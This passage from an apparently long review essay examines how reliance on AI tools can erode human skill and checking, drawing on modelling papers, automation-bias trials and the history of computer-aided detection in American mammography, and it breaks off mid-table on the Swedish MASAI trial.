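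How fast a tool gets worse also matters. If the benefit, b, falls very slowly, a dependent group returns to working without AI when b reaches about 0.45. If b drops from 1.2 to 0.1 over two years, most of the group is still using AI when b passes 0.2, because the few people working without it need time to grow in number. A sudden decline in quality, such as from a faulty update, could therefore leave a group using a tool it would have abandoned if the decline had been gradual.

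### Crowding and persistent habits

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, independently developed a very similar model. They had creative and knowledge work partly in mind, so they included crowding, where AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar work with similar tools. AI-assisted work is worth b − cx, where b is its value without crowding, c is the strength of crowding and x is the share of people who use AI.

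They first solve a simplified version in which everyone who works unaided has the average skill of the whole group. If expert work is worth 1, two stable states are possible for some values of b only when

(1 − η) − c > 8m

Here η is the lowest level to which an AI user's skill can fall, and m is the rate at which people switch spontaneously. Skill loss must push people towards AI more strongly than crowding pushes them away, by enough to outweigh spontaneous switching. With η = 0, c = 0.25 and m = 0.002, the left side is 0.75 and the right side is 0.016. The group then adopts AI when b rises above 0.925 and switches back only when b falls below 0.325.

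The range becomes much narrower once Frigerio and colleagues track each person's skill separately. Suppose 90% of people use AI. In the simplified version, average skill is 0.1, so unaided work is worth only 0.1. In reality, the remaining 10% have been practising. If ρ is 1, their average skill is 0.55, which makes unaided work far more attractive to copy. The condition for two stable states becomes

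(1 − η)/(1 + ρ) − c > 8m

and the range shrinks to between about 0.79 and 0.96. If ρ is above about 2.8, the range disappears.

A high ρ means people stick to one way of working for a long time compared with how long their skills take to change. Persistent habits weaken lock-in because those who work unaided stay good at it. Persistent habits also split the group into experts and people who can't work without AI. If people often switch between working with and without AI, everyone has middling skill and lock-in is stronger.

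Frigerio and colleagues explain how to estimate ρ for a real workplace:

ρ = 0.69 × (how long people keep to one way of working) ÷ (time to lose half of an unpractised skill)

If a skill halves in six months and people typically stay with one way of working for two months, ρ is 0.23 and lock-in is a serious possibility. If they stay with it for two years, ρ is 2.8, and with crowding at 0.25 there is practically no lock-in. A department in which the same few radiologists always read unaided would resemble the second case. It could go back to unaided reading, but only by relying on those few. A department that told every radiologist to use AI would also have very persistent habits, but these would not protect it from lock-in because nobody would stay in practice.

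Crowding matters much less in safety-critical work than in writing or design. A correct diagnosis is just as valuable when another radiologist makes the same one. If every hospital uses the same tool, they may all miss the same cancers. That collective harm is serious, but a radiologist won't see it in her own results, so it won't discourage her from using the tool. Without crowding, lock-in is more likely. In Lambiotte's version with 2% exploration, removing a crowding cost of 0.15 widens the bistable range from 0.24 to 0.34.

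The skill floor, η, probably matters more. Without crowding or spontaneous switching, the simplified condition for bistability is that b lies between η and 1. Skill loss can then keep a tool in use only if the tool performs worse than practised experts but better than people whose skill has fallen to the floor. The Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell to 79% of its earlier level. If that were the floor, a tool would have to be between 79% and 100% as good as practised doctors to be locked in. The floor could be much lower after years of use, and close to zero for people who trained with AI and never learned to work without it.

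### A tipping point in AI capability

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make a bolder claim, which is that human capability collapses abruptly once AI reaches about 85% of full capability. Their model follows a group's capability, H, and the share of its work that it delegates to AI, D, both from 0 to 1:

rate of change of H = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

rate of change of D = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

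In the first equation, people learn by doing the work themselves, learn faster if they already know something, and forget as they delegate. In the second, they delegate more when the AI's capability, K, is greater than their own and when others delegate too.

In these equations, as in Lambiotte's model, a fully skilled group that delegates nothing is stable as long as K is below 1. The figure of 0.85 comes from simulations of 100 people. Their capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 when K was 0.85 and to 0.16 when K was 0.90. Park and colleagues attribute the collapse before K reaches 1 to random fluctuations that push people over the tipping point.

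A simpler explanation for the threshold is that the simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8 and already delegate a tenth of their work. An AI at 0.85 is better than they are, so they immediately begin to delegate more. At the paper's baseline rates of learning, forgetting and adoption, such a group becomes dependent even without any randomness in the model. The threshold therefore depends heavily on the simulated people's starting conditions, and the paper is mistaken to compare AI systems' benchmark scores with it.

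The claim that dependence is practically irreversible also looks overstated. Park and colleagues estimate that a group with no capability would need about 2,000 time steps to get halfway back to full capability after losing its AI. Solving their first equation with D = 0 gives about 92 steps. A group that delegates everything takes about 100 steps to lose 95% of its capability, so recovery takes about as long as the loss. The paper's own sensitivity analysis puts recovery at 28 to 78 steps.

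Park and colleagues tried to connect their model to data, which Lambiotte and Frigerio and colleagues did not. They estimated how fast people forget in education, colonoscopy, navigation and aviation. Each estimate comes from a single published result, so the data can't show whether the model has the right mathematical form. For colonoscopy, they got 2% a week by counting the whole of the disputed fall in the Polish study as lost skill. For aviation, they used the share of pilots who failed a simulator task as though it were the share of skill each pilot had lost.

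Park and colleagues also fitted the first equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. The fit is close, but the adoption figures came from statistics rather than from the model, so it can't test whether falling skill leads people to delegate more, which is the part of the loop that produces tipping. Park and colleagues concede that current evidence doesn't support the two stable states or the threshold. They say it does support the decay rates, but that claim is too strong given how they arrived at those rates.

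### Who decides how much work goes to the AI

In many workplaces, skill has little effect on delegation because staff can't choose how much to delegate. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models one person who does some tasks alone and hands others to AI. If the share handed over is fixed, the person's skill always settles at the same level, wherever it started. In one example, a person who delegates half of their tasks ends up at a third of full skill. If the share later drops to zero, their skill recovers fully. The model has two stable states only if the person delegates more when the AI outperforms them and less when they outperform it.

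If a hospital assigns one human reader and one AI to every mammogram, the AI's share of the reading is fixed. The radiologists may lose skill, and the hospital may come to depend on the tool, but the loss of skill can't lead the radiologists to use AI more than they already do. The same is true of a control room where a written procedure determines when operators take over from the automation. In such places, skill loss could cause lock-in only by influencing the people who write the rota or the procedure.

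A manager could easily recreate the loop by comparing unaided radiologists with the AI every year and giving more work to whichever does better. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) describes such a loop at the level of the firm. In its account, a firm whose staff have little skill does best, for now, by designing jobs around automation. Those jobs offer little practice, so skill stays low and the design remains the best choice. A firm with skilled staff does best with jobs that use their skill, which keeps them skilled. Moving from the first state to the second takes a coordinated effort to change both job design and skill.

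Unlike the managers in that model, who respond to present conditions, the firm in *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) looks ahead. The firm's AI sometimes fails but outperforms its workers when it functions, and the firm decides how much to involve each worker in the task. Involving workers lowers output today but maintains skills the firm will need when the AI fails. If the firm needn't worry about staff leaving, it invests most in its least skilled workers, who have the most to gain. It may instead favour the most skilled if workers can move to a rival, because jobs that build skill help attract them.

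Such a firm pays to keep its ability to work without the AI, unlike anyone in the imitation models. Hospitals have an obvious reason to do this, since they must treat patients even when the software is down. But the firm needs a fallback less as the AI becomes more reliable, so a rational manager might let skill decline just as failures become rare and unfamiliar. The model covers only two periods, so it can't show whether a firm gets stuck. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) find that even a decision-maker who foresees the loss of skill may choose it, because they value the immediate gains more than the later losses. If a hospital makes this choice and much of the later harm falls on patients, the choice could be rational for the hospital but bad overall.

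Lambiotte's model also assumes that people can see how good their colleagues' work is and imitate the successful ones. Radiologists can rarely judge this, because a missed cancer may not come to light for years, but they can see who finishes their list first. If they copy the fastest colleague, a tool that saves time can spread among experts even if it makes them less accurate. The model's result that experts adopt only a tool that outperforms them would then not hold. The exact rule for imitation matters less. When Lambiotte let people copy only colleagues who did better than themselves, the bistable range narrowed slightly, from 0.24 to 0.20.

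### Tools that need a skilled user

In the main versions of all three skill-loss models, AI performs equally well whoever uses it. This is roughly true of software that sorts scans without human input, but it poorly describes colonoscopy AI, which can mark a polyp only if the doctor has steered the camera to it, and any tool whose false alarms someone has to recognise and dismiss.

Lambiotte tests a version in which work with AI is worth b + ks, so that a skilled user gets more out of the tool. With a crowding cost of 0.15 and 2% exploration, the bistable range shrinks quickly as k rises:

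| Extra value an expert gets from the tool (k) | Width of the bistable range |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 |

This is because the tool gets less useful as its user loses skill. A person with skill s gains b + ks − s by using AI instead of working alone. If s falls from 1 to 0, that advantage rises by 1 when k is 0, but by only 0.6 when k is 0.4.

If the range were as narrow as 0.05, history would rarely matter, because both states are stable only when a tool's benefit falls within that range. Diagnostic work has little crowding, so its range would probably be somewhat wider than these figures. Still, skill loss should be more likely to lock in software that replaces a reader than software that helps one. Caosun and Aral likewise separate the part of a tool's benefit that depends on the user's expertise from the part that doesn't. A hospital could measure both by comparing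 how much the same software helps its experts and its novices.

A tool that needs a skilled user creates a different danger. If k is 0.4, a team that loses all its skill does 0.4 worse even while the software is working normally. This can harm patients, and the hospital could miss the decline if it tests only the software. In review work, much of an expert's contribution is noticing when the tool is wrong, which she can do only if she still checks its output.

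## Why do people stop checking the tool's output?

Someone who could still spot a tool's errors may stop looking for them, because nearly every check finds nothing. Suppose an AI drafts scan reports and gets 1 in 100 wrong, and a check takes three minutes and catches 80% of errors. A radiologist who checks 100 drafts spends 300 minutes and catches 0.8 errors on average, so catching one error takes a little over six hours. If an update cuts the error rate to 1 in 1,000, catching one takes about 62 hours. At 50 drafts a day, she would catch one every five weeks.

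A check is worth making when

error rate × chance of catching an error × cost of a missed error > cost of the check

Spending 62 hours to catch one error is reasonable if missing it could kill a patient. But the patient bears most of that harm. If the explanations and lost reputation that follow a missed error are as bad for the radiologist as losing ten hours, checking is no longer worth her time once the error rate falls below about 0.6%.

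Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a worker should check when longer checks find more errors. The chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time to find one. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, fixing an error takes 10 minutes, and an error that nobody catches takes up 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile only if the error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%.

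| Tool's error rate | Best time to spend checking | Drafts that still contain an error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

As the tool's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the work gets faster but no more accurate, because the worker reduces checking just enough to cancel the improvement.

Skipping checks can therefore be sensible, but only for someone who knows the error rate. Lijo calculates that a worker would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. Too much trust also wastes more time than too little. If a tool gets more than 8.5% of drafts wrong, a worker who thinks it ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes per draft at first, but loses 34 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A worker who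 is ten times too suspicious loses only 7 minutes.

People who stop checking also stop finding out how often the tool is wrong. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites evidence that people check an automated aid more after seeing it make a mistake. A worker who no longer checks rarely sees the tool's mistakes, so she may not notice if it gets worse.

### Can an employer pay people to check?

A bonus for accurate work does little when the AI is already accurate. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, consider an AI that is wrong with probability p and a person who catches its errors with probability q. The final output is right with probability

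1 − p(1 − q)

If the tool is wrong 1% of the time, someone who never checks its output is right 99% of the time, so a bonus for each correct answer pays a worker who catches every error only about 1% more. To keep people making the same effort, the bonus has to grow in inverse proportion to the error rate, so it must rise tenfold when the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate payment rules don't solve the problem if they depend only on accuracy. Random spot checks don't solve it either, because the answer the employer inspects is nearly always right whether or not anybody checked it.

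The proposed solution is to plant known errors in a small share of cases and pay a bonus for catching them. The reward for effort then depends on how many errors the employer plants, however good the AI is. The proposal was partly meant for data labelling, where a planted error harms nobody. A hospital would need to keep planted false findings out of patients' records.

Hospitals rarely pay doctors for each correct diagnosis. Fear of blame can also motivate doctors to check the tool's output, but it has the same weakness as a bonus, because a doctor who never checks will seldom be caught. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes related work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, in which an organisation may rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures.

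### Experiments on automation bias

In these models, people decide how much to check by weighing the benefits against the drawbacks. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, can make people check even less than this weighing would lead them to.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14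 points. About 70% of participants chose to use the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from correct advice helping the other doctors.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the AI's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The ratings came from three other language models, so these doctors may have checked more themselves or deferred to the other models.

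Experience with a faulty tool doesn't necessarily correct the bias. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians each treated 60 imaginary patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and the rest as less sensitive. But in both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, and the physicians learned the outcome after each patient. They still gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both.

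At those rates, a typical physician would have seen about 19 recoveries among 27 treated patients in the "high" group, and 12 among 17 in the "low" group. The recovery rates are the same, but the physician would have more successes to remember from the first group. The disease was fictitious, so the physicians couldn't use medical knowledge to question the labels, as they might at work.

Experience offers some protection against accepting the tool's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% when they read the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Experience protected readers less in an older experiment by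 Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. In that experiment, 27 radiologists received correct suggestions for ten mammograms and then wrong ones for 12 of the next 40. On those 12, accuracy fell from about 80% in both groups to 20% among inexperienced readers and 46% among very experienced ones.

Some studies find little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample before seeing the AI's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, while correct advice fixed a wrong judgement in 29. Time pressure didn't make the harmful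 reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

By contrast, doctors missed most of the errors in a study by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of these, and only one caught all four.

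The effort of checking may explain much of this difference. The pathologists had already made their own estimates, so comparing them with the AI's took no extra work. The physicians had a fluent draft in front of them and would have had to look for mistakes. Similarly, in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort.

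It is hard to say how often people miss errors in ordinary work. In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong in a fifth to a half of cases. Tools in everyday use are usually wrong far less often, which should make people check less. But mistakes in the experiments could not harm patients, so the participants may have been less careful than usual.

### The Biswas model

Even when managers install a tool for everyone, colleagues can still influence whether people check its output. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who each face 100 tasks. For each task, a person works alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or verifies it, favouring whichever option they expect to give the best result for the least effort. Verifying shows them how good the AI's answer was, while accepting it unchecked gives them a weaker and over-optimistic signal.

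Biswas then lets people see what their contacts do. The appeal of accepting an answer unchecked rises by s × π, where s is the strength of social influence and π is the share of a person's contacts who accepted an answer unchecked in the previous round. With a poor AI and hard tasks, this feedback cut the share of tasks on which people verified the answer from 29% to 0.4%. Overreliance rose from 0.30 to 0.51. It is the average score over all tasks, where a wrong answer accepted unchecked scores 1, a partly right one accepted unchecked scores ½, and anything else scores 0.

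In Biswas's main simulations, the shape of the network made almost no difference. Without the feedback, overreliance was 0.30 to 0.31 whether people had random contacts or a few people had very many, and with it, overreliance was about 0.51 in both cases. People in these simulations learn from one another's results with the same AI, which are equally informative whoever they come from. Centola and Macy, by contrast, found that rearranging a few ties could stop a cascade. Network shape mattered more in Biswas's simulations when people passed on opinions instead of results. If the best-connected people distrusted the AI at the start, overreliance fell to 0.27.

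A simplified version of the model shows when a group could tip. People either accept answers unchecked or are careful, and the share who accept them, u, settles where

u = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(su − c)))

Here c is the advantage of being careful when nobody else is skipping checks. Decisiveness, θ, is how strongly people favour the better option. Two stable states are possible only if θs is greater than 4 and c lies within a certain range. With θ = 10 and s = 0.6, θs is 6 and the range for c is about 0.26 to 0.34. If c is 0.3, the group settles with either 7% or 93% of people accepting answers unchecked, depending on where it started. Nearly everyone ends up accepting answers unchecked if c is 0.2, and nearly everyone ends up careful if c is 0.4.

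The full simulation showed no hysteresis. Groups that began with low trust in the AI reached the same level of verification as groups that began with high trust, at every strength of social influence. This held even at θ = 30, where θs reaches 18 and the simplified model has a much wider bistable range. Biswas attributes the difference between the two models to random variation, differences between people, and changes in the advantage of being careful as people learn.

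Seeing colleagues skip checks can therefore explain how a group comes to overrely on AI, but in Biswas's simulation it doesn't lock the group in, because people go back to checking if the social influence weakens. The simulation leaves out the loss of skill through disuse, which was enough to produce two stable states in Lambiotte's model, so a model with both effects might behave differently. Biswas also has no field data on how strongly colleagues influence one another. If the simulation is right, checking would decline gradually, which managers might find harder to notice than a sudden collapse.

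### Hila's dilemma and the employer

Hila's prisoner's dilemma is a collective action problem, in which each person saves effort by skipping checks and shared standards fall. With invented numbers, a radiologist's payoffs might be:

| | Colleagues check | Colleagues don't check |
|---|---|---|
| She checks | 3 | 1 |
| She doesn't check | 4 | 2 |

A worker's payoff rises by 1 if she skips checks, whatever her colleagues do. If everyone skips them, each worker gets 2, although each would have got 3 if everyone had checked. Hila defines "delegation lock-in" as a state in which careful people have to delegate too, because they would otherwise fall behind the majority. This state may not last, since undetected errors can build up until it becomes unstable. A minority who value accuracy or understanding may also keep checking. The paper assumes the order of the payoffs and doesn't measure them.

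A hospital can require checks and penalise staff who skip them, which the players in a prisoner's dilemma cannot do to each other. Suppose it takes 2 points from anyone it catches skipping a check. If it catches more than half of those who skip, checking becomes the best choice for everybody. Hila accepts that audits, mandates and penalties can change the payoffs in this way. For a single employer, then, the dilemma persists only if checks are hard to observe. They often are, because a computer can record that a radiologist opened a scan and signed the report, but not whether she thought about it.

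Staff interests may also conflict with their employer's, even when they don't conflict with each other. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who loses less from an error than the institution does. In its illustrative example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks alone and the AI succeeds at 65%. One can calculate the AI's effect from the paper's figures for a worker of middling efficiency. A worker who is bad at spotting the AI's errors hands over every task and checks nothing, so success falls to 65%. A worker who is good at spotting them also hands over every task but checks the results, so success rises to about 80%. Both workers are better off than before, but the institution loses from the first and gains from the second.

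The two accounts predict different reactions to a rule that makes checks compulsory. In Hila's dilemma, staff would vote for the rule if it applied to everyone, because each person's payoff would rise from 2 to 3. In the model by Huang and colleagues, the worker who is bad at spotting errors would be worse off under the rule and would probably comply in name only. A hospital could ask its radiologists which rule they would want, and whether they would accept a longer working day to follow it.

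Managers may not want much checking either. A hospital that requires a full reading of every scan but allows one minute for each has, in effect, decided that most scans won't be read in full. The prisoner's dilemma fits better between organisations than within one, for example between hospitals that rely on each other's records or firms that compete on speed. No single employer can set the rules for all of them, though a regulator might.

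### The nominal reviewer

Vinas and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight of AI in high-risk work such as healthcare. An organisation can appear to comply by having someone sign off each output. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that this person may see too little of the work, see it too late, have no practical way to check it, or lack the power to stop it.

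A reviewer who depends on the tool can hide it because the records of careful and careless review look alike. If the tool is wrong in 1% of cases and a careful reviewer catches 80% of its errors, she overrules it in 0.8% of cases, while a reviewer who never checks overrules it in none. A manager would have to see about 370 cases in a row without an objection to be 95% confident that a reviewer was catching fewer than 80% of the errors. If the tool is wrong in 0.1% of cases, the manager would have to see about 3,700.

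Reviewers' stated trust or confidence doesn't reliably show whether they are catching the tool's errors. In the study by Biro and colleagues, 90% of the physicians called the AI's drafts trustworthy, although they missed most of the flawed ones. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mainly of nurses, found that participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed.

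The German breast screening programme shows how working practices can change while every scan still has a human reader. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that the software gave radiologists a separate list of scans the AI had tagged as normal, so that they could read them faster. Some radiologists read all of these in one batch, then switched to other software for the rest, partly because it made discussions with colleagues easier. This doesn't show that they read the scans tagged as normal carelessly, but a regulator who only counted human readings couldn't tell whether they did.

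A radiologist who merely confirms the AI's verdict adds nothing as a second reader. If the AI misses 20% of cancers, the pair also misses 20%, whereas two independent readers who each missed 20% would together miss only 4%. The paperwork still lists a human reader for every scan. Managers may also count on her as the hospital's fallback if the AI fails, and discover during an outage that she can't read all the scans in the time available.

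*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) warns that organisations are more exposed when they cannot identify people who fail to evaluate the AI's output. These organisations are also less likely to notice that the tool has lost its advantage. If reviewers have stopped checking, they will agree with nearly all of the tool's output even if it has become much worse, so managers who judge the tool by reviewers' objections will not see the decline.

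## What besides lost skill holds a tool in place?

An organisation can keep a tool whose benefits are in doubt even if its staff work just as well without it. American breast clinics did this for years with computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to consider.

### CAD in American mammography

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms in 1998, but three years later radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

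By then, researchers already had evidence against it. In 2007, a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published results from 43 clinics in three states, seven of which had started using CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, the share of women recalled for further tests rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, and biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. Radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before they had CAD and 4.20 afterwards. Per 10,000 mammograms, that is about 310 more recalls, 29 more biopsies and 0.5 more cancers found. The CAD readings included only 156 women with cancer, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. But Fenton, Abraham and colleagues later studied more than 1.6 million film mammograms and again found more recalls without better detection, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

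Lehman and colleagues then examined digital mammograms, which had largely replaced film. They compared 495,818 examinations read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009, and used cancer registries to find out which women had cancer.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Share of cancers found | 85.3% | 87.3% |
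| Share of cancer-free examinations correctly cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Share of cancers found by the 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD didn't change the result, so inexperience with the software doesn't explain it. The last row suggests that CAD made radiologists miss cancers, perhaps because they overlooked those it hadn't marked. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about that figure, since it comes from a subgroup and radiologists may have used CAD more on difficult cases. The safer conclusion is that CAD made little difference to accuracy.

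The number of false marks helps explain why. On the most optimistic estimate Lehman and colleagues cite, CAD would reveal one extra cancer in every 1,000 women but also make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist would have to act on the one useful mark while dismissing thousands of others.

Clinics kept using CAD anyway. Researchers who expected a decline surveyed random samples of American mammography facilities three times and found that, among those with digital equipment, 91% used CAD in 2008, 90% in 2011 and 92% in 2016. The study by Lehman and colleagues had appeared only months before the last survey, so these figures mainly show that clinics didn't cut back after the two earlier studies.

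### What kept clinics using it

Payment is the best-supported explanation. Medicare paid roughly $7 per examination for CAD, and many private insurers paid more than $20. At those rates, a clinic that did 10,000 screening examinations a year would have lost $70,000 to $200,000 or more in annual income by turning the software off, minus any savings on the software. Lehman and colleagues put the national cost at over $400 million a year.

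Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) took off only after Medicare raised its payment, which is consistent with payment helping to keep the tool in place. The difference between private offices and hospitals is also consistent with this. In 2008, private offices used CAD for 81% of Medicare screening mammograms and hospitals for 70%, according to *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010). The owners of a private office probably gain more directly from an extra fee, though the offices may differ from hospitals in other ways too.

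Insurers found it hard to stop paying for computer-aided detection (CAD). ODS, an insurer in Oregon, planned to do so after a negative study but reversed its decision after reviewing the literature, according to AuntMinnie's *Oregon CAD flare-up subsides, but questions remain*. Medicare had less freedom because Congress had required it to cover CAD, so Fenton appealed to Congress in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*.

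Many radiologists could also reasonably believe that CAD worked. A 2008 study found that it helped a single reader detect more cancers with only a small rise in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. Its lead researcher, Gromet, argued that most American practices couldn't afford or find a second human reader. But belief in CAD doesn't fully explain its use. In a survey of 257 radiologists, reported in Health Imaging's *Study*, participants had more confidence in double reading than in CAD, yet far more of them routinely used CAD. One possible explanation, given in Dartmouth's *Radiologists increasingly use computer-aided detection for mammography interpretation*, is that CAD brought in extra payment, while double reading took more of radiologists' time.

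The role of legal liability is harder to judge. In AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*, Fenton said CAD spread partly because radiologists had a legitimate concern about missing cancers, but that concern need not involve lawsuits. Once nearly every clinic uses a tool, a radiologist who misses a cancer may have to explain in court why she worked without it. But CAD could also count against her if she dismissed a mark that turned out to be a cancer. Comparing clinics in states with different malpractice laws would help show which effect is stronger.

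Digital mammography made CAD more convenient, because with film somebody first had to scan each image into a computer. But clinics with digital equipment didn't have to use CAD. In the study by Lehman and colleagues, radiologists read about a fifth of digital mammograms without it.

### After separate payment ended

The separate billing codes for CAD disappeared in January 2017, according to a notice from the insurer EmblemHealth (2016). *Reporting Mammography Services* (2016), published in CPT Assistant, the American Medical Association's guide to its billing codes, explained that new codes combined CAD with the mammogram because CAD had become typical, not because of the evidence against it. The change was meant to reflect "the current standard of care". Payment had encouraged clinics to use CAD, and that use then became a reason to treat it as part of an ordinary mammogram.

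CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, kept its existing mammography codes for 2017 but changed their descriptions to include computer-aided detection (CAD) "when performed". Clinics could then bill the same code whether or not they used CAD, so they no longer earned anything extra from it. This should have been a good test of whether payment kept CAD in use, but bills no longer showed who used it, and nobody seems to have repeated the national survey since 2016.

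Some clinics have replaced CAD with newer AI instead of returning to unaided reading. Ridley's *Switching from CAD to AI improves performance of screening DBT* reports that radiologists at a hospital in Muncie, Indiana, performed better on four measures after such a switch. The hospital compared the new software with CAD, so the results don't show how much better the software is than a radiologist alone. If CAD had made those radiologists less accurate, part of the improvement would come from removing it. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* describes a more recent survey of 215 American breast radiologists, in which about 47% had adopted AI for detecting cancer and its benefits fell short of their expectations.

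### Was this lock-in?

The clinics depended on CAD for income but apparently not for accuracy. The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without it could still read mammograms well without it. CAD therefore fails the test for dependence, so it also fails the test for lock-in to AI. There is also no evidence that giving it up became harder each year. Sydow and colleagues would probably not call it path dependence either, since in their account a path begins with success, and CAD had never clearly improved detection in ordinary clinics.

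This case is closer to the kind of failure Liebowitz and Margolis recognise, in which people know of a better option and could have it. Unaided reading was about as accurate and cost less. But each clinic responded sensibly to what insurers paid, so the failure lay in the payment rules. At least in principle, those rules are easier to change than lost skill is to rebuild.

By contrast, double reading was standard in at least 12 European countries by 2008, and studies suggested that it raises cancer detection by 4% to 14%, according to ecancer's *Study shows that computer-aided detection has a role to play*. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a British trial of 31,057 women, tested whether one reader with computer-aided detection could match two readers. Detection rates were similar, although each method found cancers that the other missed, according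 to Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology*. Britain still kept the second reader after the trial.

American and British clinics kept to different methods for years, but they worked under different conditions. American clinics earned a fee for each use of CAD, whereas British ones belonged to a national screening programme. Rules can also hold the older method in place. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes, for example, that Germany's screening programme requires two independent radiologists. The comparison between American and British clinics shows that wealthy countries could run screening programmes without CAD, but it can't show that the system is bistable and that an early accident set the two groups on separate paths.

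### When the second reader has gone

An American clinic could turn CAD off without hiring anyone, because one radiologist was already reading each mammogram. Newer AI can take over work that a person used to do, and an organisation that then stops using it has to find staff to do that work again.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, breast screening with AI required 44% fewer readings by radiologists than screening without it (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The AI group needed 61,248 readings for 53,043 women, and the comparison group needed 109,692 for 52,872.

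The trial's final results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, who followed the women to find cancers that appeared between screening rounds. Converting both sets of figures to a programme of 100,000 women gives:

| Per 100,000 women | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
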